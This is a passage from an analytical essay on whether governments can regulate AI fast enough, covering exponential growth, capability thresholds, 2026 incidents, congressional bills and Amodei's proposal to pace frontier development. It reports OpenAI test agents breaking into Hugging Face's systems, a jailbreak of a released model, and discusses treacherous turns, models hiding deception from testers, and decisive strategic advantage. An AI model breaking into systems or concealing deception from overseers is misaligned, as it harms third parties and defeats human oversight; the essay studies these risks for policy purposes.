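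Waiting to learn more is often sensible, but learning takes time. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal on AI governance, acknowledges that uncertainty about AI makes delay tempting. According to *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, however, an epidemic that grows as quickly as early Covid leaves "effectively no time to learn" before the authorities must decide.

### Straight lines

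Part of the delay in a democracy is the time people take to believe they have a problem, and people are bad at judging exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run with American participants in the second half of March 2020.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. So they mistook accelerating growth for steady growth, though they did not think the problem was small. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

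In the second experiment, some participants read a short warning that cases double every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses came closer to the true curve but didn't match it, and they supported social distancing more than the others. In the third, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the total in 15 days. Half were asked to estimate it in five three-day steps. Their final predictions were 173% higher than those of participants who made a single estimate, and they showed more support for distancing and a lockdown.

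The effects on support were statistically significant, but not strongly so (P = 0.019 and 0.024), and the experiments measured opinions rather than behavior. Earlier studies had found the bias hard to correct, even among people with mathematical training. Lammers and colleagues thought their participants learned more readily because the virus threatened them personally. People may feel less threatened by AI, and so learn less readily.

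The same mistake would be serious in AI policy. Suppose an official learns that the time horizon has risen from 8 hours to 16 in four months. Adding eight hours every four months gives 52 hours after another year and a half, whereas continued doubling gives about 360. If a law based on the linear forecast took effect then, the time horizon it assumed would be about seven times too short.

### A longer horizon is not a larger harm

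The comparison with the pandemic has a weak point. Twice as many infections do roughly twice the harm, since each one can hurt someone, but doubling a time horizon doesn't double anything a legislature cares about.

Whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale. Much the same progress is nearly a straight line on Epoch AI's index. Over 18 months, the horizon grows 23-fold, while the index rises 21 points, about an eighth of its current level. Neither figure measures harm, so the objection is right that the first table does not show AI will be 23 times as dangerous by the time a law arrives. The objection also weakens the case for applying the delay limit, which holds only if the thing to be controlled grows exponentially.

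But a law has to describe the systems it covers and say what their makers must do. A safety routine in which an employee reviews an AI agent's work every two days may suit an agent that can manage two-day tasks, but it suits one that can manage nine-week tasks much less well, regardless of how much the potential harm has changed. The number of doublings therefore still shows how outdated the law's description of AI will be.

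Harm can also stay low for a long time and then rise steeply. An attack on a computer network might need 60 hours of an expert's work and do no damage unless it is complete. Models with a 16-hour horizon would rarely finish it. If the horizon doubled every four months, models would finish it half the time within eight months, well before a law that takes 18 months could apply. The growth factor would then understate how much changes during the delay.

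### How fast people put AI to use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the table tracks the wrong timescales. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but only as fast as people learned to use them. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to take up the products, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios altogether.

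On this view, institutions have to deal with AI as people use it, and that use changes much more slowly than what the best model can do. Narayanan, in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. O'Reilly, drawing on a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports that about a year after the first reasoning models appeared, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day.

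If AI use doubled every 18 months, a law that took 18 months to pass would have to deal with only twice as much use, even though capability had grown 23-fold. The limit for delayed correction would be 26 months, which an ordinary EU law would meet but the AI Act would not. This is a strong reply to the arithmetic in areas such as medicine and the courts, where mistakes are serious and adoption is slow. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not apply to laws on the harms AI already does, such as deepfakes. Slow adoption would give legislators time to pass those laws.

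Total use has grown faster than that, though. The revenue of the leading AI companies, a rough measure of use, was doubling about every seven months in 2024 and every four by early 2026, as fast as the horizons in the table. Revenue started from a low base, its growth may come from heavier use by programmers who already use AI, and it is a poor measure of use in hospitals. But this growth does not support the idea that the load on regulators grows far more slowly than capability everywhere.

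Slow adoption is also hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that AI had not been used to manipulate elections on the scale many people feared. Few foresaw how common AI companions would become, or that flattering chatbots might harm some users' mental health. A legislature that tried to get ahead of adoption in 2022 might have regulated election manipulation and missed these other developments.

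They acknowledge two limits to their argument. One concerns misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They also think that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best ones. For criminals, then, the relevant pace is close to that of AI capabilities.

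Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because this would gain a few months at best and require increasingly intrusive controls. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves. But they concede that such help depends on ordinary lawmaking and funding, which decades of added veto points and procedure have slowed in the United States, so their preferred remedy is as slow as the laws in the table.

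The other limit concerns AI research itself. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the scenario *AI 2027* has superintelligence emerge in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from a back-and-forth between research and real-world use. An AI company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for customers to adopt them or regulators to approve them. METR's evidence from Anthropic, though uncertain, suggests that this use is already speeding up research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement. But as AI Impacts pointed out, such a loop need not produce a discontinuity, and a smooth one would still escape the limits the argument depends on.

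### Rules that name a capability

Laws that set fixed capability thresholds can become outdated especially quickly. Suppose the best models have a 16-hour horizon, and legislators require special safeguards for any model above 40 hours. The threshold would look far-sighted when they drafted it, but with four-month doublings, the leading models would pass it in little more than five months, and freely available ones perhaps a few months later. When the law took effect after 18 months, it would cover nearly every serious model but have no rules written for the leading ones, which would by then be at 360 hours.

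A law could instead require each developer to test its most capable model before using it, publish the results and report serious incidents. Such a law sets no capability threshold, so it applies to a 360-hour model as well as to a 16-hour one. Liability likewise applies at any level of capability, because it makes a developer pay for whatever harm its product causes. It also shortens the delay, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to act promptly on what it learns. The objection to the arithmetic largely succeeds for these rules, since most of the growth during the response time does not make them obsolete.

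Such rules still contain assumptions about what AI systems are and where they cause harm. The EU's AI Act sorted systems by their purpose, so legislators had to amend the draft to cover general-purpose models. Reporting duties have similar gaps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's duty to report incidents has important limitations, and regulators will have to interpret it in light of its purpose if they want similar cases reported to them.

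A legal duty to test may last for decades while the tests go out of date within months, as METR's did when models reached time horizons of 16 hours. Someone has to keep writing new tests, which also takes time. Liability avoids this problem but depends on a court being able to make the company pay afterwards. A developer that could cause more damage than it is worth has little reason to guard against the damage it couldn't pay for.

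## Does smoothness give institutions warning they can use?

Rules that go out of date are less of a problem if legislators can see what is coming and revise them in time. A smooth takeoff should make that easier even when it is short. Weaker versions of a danger appear before the full one, so people can study it while it does little harm. Past progress is a guide to future progress, so officials can plan for next year's models and decide in advance what to do when a model passes some test. No project leaps far past the rest, so other companies' models will probably soon match what one company's best model can do.

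In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett applies the first of these points to the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while its makers can still modify it and turns against them once they can't. Developers could try to make sure that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could shut down deceptive systems as they appear. If a system might suddenly become far more capable than the rest of civilisation, developers need extreme caution, because they have one chance to give it the right values. In a continuous takeoff, Barnett thinks dealing with problems as they arise is much more practical, because each system is only slightly better than the earlier ones, which developers can use to monitor it. He expects a failure to look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, than a sudden conquest of the world.

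Barnett adds that people who expect a continuous takeoff should focus on the problems that nobody can solve as they come up. Deception may be one of them. Suppose a developer retires every model it catches deceiving its testers. The remaining models are either honest or better at hiding their deception, and the developer may not know which. Catching early cases helps only if detection improves at least as fast as deception.

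OpenAI made a similar case about society as a whole in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay by Sam Altman. It argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, adapt and put rules in place. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning a long time between the first AGI and much more powerful successors. The essay suggested that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely because it leaves a smaller compute overhang, the stock of chips that a new kind of AI could use at once. If AGI arrives late, that stock will be larger, and the first AGI could expand onto it very quickly. But early AI products also bring in money that pays for more chips, so an early start may enlarge the stock.

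### How early a warning has to come

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the danger arrives. Suppose an attack on computer networks becomes practical when models reach a time horizon of 360 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. To respond in time, an institution that takes L months has to act on evidence from a model whose horizon is at least L/4 doublings below 360 hours.

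| Response time | Doublings before the danger | Time horizon when the warning must appear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.1 | 330 hours |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 127 hours |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 16 hours |
| 39 months | 9.75 | 25 minutes |

Slower institutions have to act on weaker evidence. An agency that can act in two weeks can wait until a model can almost carry out the attack, when the evidence is strong. A legislature that takes 39 months has to start when the best models complete half of the tasks that take a person 25 minutes. Those models pose no threat to a network, and anyone who proposed a law because of them would be asking colleagues to trust an extrapolation over nearly ten doublings.

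Extrapolation also can't show how capable a model must be to carry out the attack, however smooth progress is. Capability stayed close to its trend in 2026, and the trend gives a rough date for a 360-hour horizon, but it doesn't show whether the attack requires one that long. If 90 hours is enough, the attack becomes practical eight months earlier than planned, even though every model arrived on schedule.

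### The fire alarm

Yudkowsky doubts that any warning would be enough to make people act together. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he starts from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that even when people can already smell smoke, a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so they can leave without looking foolish.

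In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will give everyone a clear signal that it is time to act on AGI. Experts can be wrong about their own field until very late. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later. So some respected people will still be calm when the signs of AGI are already there, and everyone else will follow their example and do nothing.

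A smooth takeoff could make this worse, because each model is only a little better than the last and no single release stands out. It could also help if several companies' models cause small accidents over a year, because each accident may persuade a few more people, and a majority may eventually form without any one event that convinces everybody. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if people need to agree all at once, and weaker if one official already has the power to act alone.

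### A lead without a leap

The least secure advantage of smoothness is that no project gets far ahead. Kokotajlo disputed it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), using Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Kokotajlo argues that a lead of a given length is worth more when technology improves faster. Suppose a country that was 30 years ahead in technology could have dominated its rivals at the old pace. At ten times the pace, three years would be enough, and at a hundred times, less than four months. On this argument, a leader could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden jump, by staying the same number of months ahead while everything speeds up.

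Barnett would reply that by the time anyone has an ultraintelligent machine, the world will already have machines that are nearly as good, so the new machine's advantage over people and those machines combined will be modest. This holds if other people own the second-best machines, but if the company with the best machine owns them too, they add to its lead. In practice, a long lead is hard to keep because employees change jobs and companies copy one another's methods. But a lead of a few months is normal in AI, and on Kokotajlo's argument a few months could eventually be enough.

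Secrecy can also make a company's smooth progress look like a series of jumps to outsiders. If a company's best model improves with a four-month doubling time but the company releases one model a year, the public sees an eightfold jump each time. Legislators who watch only released models miss the intermediate warnings.

### Warnings and responses in 2026

Several dangers did appear in a mild form during 2026. The table counts the days from each event to an institution's response.

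| Event | Institution | Response | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warn bank chiefs about cyber risks, 7 April | 0 |
| 7 April: the same announcement | Two members of the House of Representatives | Publish a draft AI bill, 4 June | 58 |
| 9 June: Anthropic publishes its safety assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Orders export controls on both models, 12 June | 3 |
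| 12 June: the export-control order | US Commerce Department | Lifts the controls, 30 June | 18 |
| 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face | Members of the House | Introduce two AI bills, 23 July | 2 |
| 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive says the industry must slow down | White House | Signs a voluntary accord with six companies, 29 September | 17 |
| 29 September: the accord | AI companies, under White House supervision | Deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, 31 December | 93 |
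| 3 November: Democrats win both houses of Congress | Congress | New members take their seats, 3 January 2027 | 61 |
| 21 July: the Hugging Face disclosure | Congress | No federal AI safety law by 4 December | 136 so far |

The first warning was about hacking. Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model could reshape cybersecurity, and gave it first to a group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could secure important software. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to a meeting at the Treasury the same day. The timing suggests that officials knew about the model beforehand, though many of the bankers were already in Washington. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About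 Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that a White House adviser later confirmed the meeting on television.

The second warning prompted a much stronger measure. In June, Amazon told the government that it had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which was the version of Mythos that Anthropic had made safe enough for the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) describes the order that followed, which required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The company said that the jailbreaks were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

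The government then let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again from 28 June, and withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The order was the first major use of American export law against AI models rather than chips. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

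The break-in at Hugging Face came next, on 11–13 July according to OpenAI's technical report, 95 days after the Mythos announcement. This interval gives a rough test of the argument from warnings. By then the executive branch had warned the banks, imposed an order and lifted it, and Congress had produced a discussion draft. None of these actions could have stopped the attack, because they concerned outsiders who might misuse a released model, and the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, running on an unreleased model during a test. The Mythos announcement was a warning about a capability, but few officials were watching the route that led to the first serious incident.

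The harm was limited, and it would be unfair to expect a government to prevent every accident within three months. But the episode weakens the idea that institutions can learn from an early, mild version of a danger what the later one will be like.

### Fast orders and informal deals

The executive branch could act within days because a single department could issue and withdraw the order without anyone else's agreement. This helps with the first of Yudkowsky's problems, getting people to agree that it is time to act.

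The same freedom makes such measures unreliable. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. A company that disagrees about the evidence, as Anthropic did, has to negotiate privately. Other companies can't tell in advance what would bring a similar order against them. The president who made the policy, or a later one, can drop it without a vote. Gold also stresses that the United States had no consistent framework for these decisions.

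President Trump's position shows how much this approach depends on who is in office. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September he called the concern about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, though he added that the government already had great power over the companies. Two weeks later he signed the accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

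iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies in the accord promised internal controls that track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. Outside auditors could notice dangers that released models do not reveal, so the accord at least addresses the right gap. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

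On 4 October Trump announced a new body to coordinate the government's work on AI, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. Among its first steps, twelve days later, it told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its 120 days run into February 2027, seven months after the break-in.

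### A regulator without jurisdiction

Unlike the United States, the EU had a law on general-purpose models before the break-in, and the Commission gained the power to fine their makers in August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale in Europe, according to Parekh (2026), whose newsletter *AI* summarises a New York Times report based on more than 20 interviews. The break-in happened during a test, so it was unclear whether the Act covered it.

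The Commission was also still building its capacity. Its AI safety unit had about 40 people. It appointed the Act's 60-member scientific panel on the most advanced models only in June 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force. In early September Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials to prepare her annual speech, and AI dominated the discussion. By the end of the month the commissioners had not decided whether to propose tougher rules, partly because the rules might hurt Europe's economy if no one else adopted similar ones.

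The European case is evidence that late laws are not the only problem. Europe had the AI Act, but its drafters had written it around products on the market, so the regulator could read about an accident inside a laboratory but had little power to follow up on the warning.

### The bills in Congress

American legislators noticed the warnings too. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. LawAI (2026) reports that Lori Trahan agreed and wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), their draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared on 4 June, in the same few weeks as a safety bill in Illinois and a White House executive order on AI security.

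Seven weeks later they turned the part on advanced models into the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the date as 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill was already in preparation, so the timing was more coincidence than response, but the incident gave its supporters an argument. In a statement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said the incident was exactly the kind that should not stay behind closed doors.

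*Congress moves at tech pace* compares the two versions. The draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, and the bill gave them 72 hours. The bill defined a critical safety incident by four separate triggers, three of which do not require any harm. Requiring such reports is a sensible way to use a smooth takeoff, since the near misses are the warnings. But the same analysis objects that the government would see a lot and could act only on large events.

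Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

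The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, the event that made it topical. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others, and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would be exempt during its first year, when it is most likely to be the best in the world.

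By September, Congress had several bills but no plan to vote on any of them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed FRONTIER as pending in committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressing their leaders for a vote on a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on another Senate draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws.

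The proposals were much stronger by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would add | Stage in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, liability for unintended harm to others | Discussion draft |
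| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A licence before any advanced model's release | New Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent evaluations, no binding federal safety standards | Revision of the July bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security | In committee since July |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent) | A permanent prohibition | Proposed, no vote scheduled |

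The SAFE AI Act is the first that would let a regulator limit the pace of progress directly, including by requiring a set amount of human oversight over AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but see its timing as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on the first day of the new session, those measures would apply from July 2028. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, so on that forecast only the emergency power would be available in time.

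### Warning, time or disagreement

Lack of warning explains little of the delay. By 2026, Congress had been hearing about AI for three years. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums with experts and executives in 2023. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed despite bipartisan support. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy, because it kept voters from learning why rules were needed. In 2026 the warnings were public, and the companies asked for regulation. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

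Some legislators did say they lacked time. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, mentioned a tight schedule and other priorities. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Rick Scott, who listed a budget and election security among Congress's unfinished work and asked whether anyone thought it would get AI done. But Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in thirteen days and the first big pandemic relief act in eight, so a short calendar matters mainly when members have not agreed that a subject should come first.

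Members' disagreement about whether the danger was serious explains more. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the industry's warnings were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to lead. Both had seen the same events as Hawley, who wanted mandatory testing, so more events of the same size might not have changed the outcome.

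They also disagreed about how a federal law should affect state laws. The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He objected that the draft turned a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling and would stop states from dealing with new harms. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but also opposed it for overriding state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. This old argument about federal power has little to do with the speed of AI development.

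A third disagreement was over who should be in charge. Different bills gave the job to Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after the Democrats' victory, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. Senators had not decided whether to create a committee of their own.

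Yet disagreement and lack of time are related causes, because people need time to change their minds. Positions did move in 2026. None of the three strongest proposals in December would override stricter state laws, an outcome that would have been hard to imagine from the June draft. The change lost some support, since Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's new version, but the SAFE AI Act had gained a Republican sponsor. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to assess incidents and advise Congress on its response. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

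These shifts took eight months, from the Mythos announcement in April to the December bills. With time horizons doubling every four months, the length of task a model can manage grew about fourfold in that time. Smoothness helps people reach agreement only if they have enough time to look at the evidence. In a takeoff lasting decades, another few years of incidents, hearings and elections would probably bring Congress to some agreement, and the rules would still arrive early in the process. In a takeoff of two or three years, accumulating the same evidence uses up much of the time available.

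A larger accident could make governments act faster. Senator Mark Warner told the AP that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". The emergency laws of 2008 and 2020 support him, since both followed visible disasters that had already done great harm. For AI, the event would have to be bad enough to convince people like Johnson and small enough that governments could still control what came next. The Hugging Face break-in was small enough, but it wasn't bad enough to convince them. A smooth takeoff doesn't guarantee an event that meets both conditions, let alone one that comes 18 months before the rules are needed.

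## Can institutions gain time?

A government that cannot respond in time has three ways to improve its position. It can make AI companies wait, which lengthens the takeoff. It can decide in advance what it will do when a certain sign appears, so there is less to argue about when it does. Or it can speed up its own work.

### Amodei's speed limit

The best-known proposal for lengthening the takeoff comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the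 whole internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they had. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that laws take time while AI moves quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

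Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, submit the model to outside testing, and give embedded evaluators much the same access as employees. The other two parts, a waiting period and a set of capability thresholds, would limit the pace of development itself.

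During the waiting period, nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could later extend it substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

Anthropic's own version is much shorter. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days, though it may lengthen this over time. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, in which the model first learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

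Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which criticizes the proposal, reports that the company had told investors in October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to protect its model from theft. The company also used the delay for safety and security work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it moved dozens of technical staff to this work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

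### What the waits add up to

If time horizons double every four months, a 90-day wait lasts about three quarters of a doubling, a 60-day wait about half, and a 14-day wait little more than a tenth. The six-week pretraining delay lasts about a third. Each of these is short compared with the four and a half doublings that pass while the EU adopts an ordinary law, but the waiting period would apply again to every major model.

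The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much time Anthropic's version would gain. He assumed that the company is six generations of models away from losing the ability to stop its AI, and that research stands still during each 14-day wait, which gives a total of 84 days. He thinks both assumptions are generous to Amodei.

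Assuming that research stands still during the wait greatly overstates the delay, because the company can keep using its older models. If each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before, researchers using the old model for 90 days do as much as they would have done in 72 days with the new one, so the company loses only 18 days.

| Length of each wait | Share of a four-month doubling | Gained over six models if research stops | Gained over six models if research continues with older models |
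|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.12 | 84 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 0.49 | 360 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 0.74 | 540 days | 108 days |

Amodei's proposed law would gain the year or more he wants only if companies did no other work while they waited. If they kept working, six waits would gain two and a half to three and a half months. The waits would gain more time if each new model sped up research more. For example, a model that doubled the speed of research would turn a 90-day wait into a 45-day delay.

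So the waiting period has the least effect when AI is only a modest help and the most when the feedback loop is strong. The next table adds waits to the earlier example in which each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last. It assumes that the speed of research depends only on the best model that has finished its wait.

| Months since the start | Growth with no wait | Growth with 14-day waits | Growth with 90-day waits |
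|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17 times | 15 times | About 10 times |
| 18 | About 1,300 times | About 400 times | About 70 times |

With a fixed wait, the formula no longer reaches infinity, because a new model cannot start improving its successors the moment it exists. But growth still speeds up, and with 90-day waits it reaches 1,300-fold at about month 23 instead of month 18. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, who called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. These figures support his criticism, at least for waits of the length Amodei first suggested.

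Amodei's wording also leaves a loophole. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* estimates that noticeably better models used to come every six to nine months, then every three to four, and might soon come every one or two. A company that released a small upgrade every month could claim that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the newest one that has completed the waiting period.

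### Thresholds instead of a compute cap

A government could also slow AI by capping the compute a company may use to train a model. Compute is fairly easy to check, since large training runs need many chips for a long time. But a cap treats careful and careless companies alike, and a company that finds a more efficient algorithm can build a stronger model under the same cap.

Amodei would rather have an agency set capability levels and the safety and security measures each requires. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed commentary, reports that he names the Commerce Department's AI testing centre as a suitable agency. The agency could block a company from training or deploying a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains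 that this would tie the pace of capabilities to progress in protective measures. The rule might therefore delay a company for a year if its safety research went badly, and not at all if it went well.

The agency would have to judge when a model is safe enough, and Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody can yet do that reliably. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule that depends less on such judgments. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research, and the government would adjust the minimum as measured capabilities changed. Auditors would not have to decide which research counts as safety, because companies would publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used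 that compute to get ahead would therefore give its advances to competitors.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that its requirements would constrain companies. He does not know how to write a risk-report requirement that a company couldn't satisfy on paper while ignoring its purpose. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another for its own use. Embedded evaluators have also had less access than the companies promised, because employee-like access would expose trade secrets. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

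Amodei says he rejects a pause because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out.

### Rivals at home and in China

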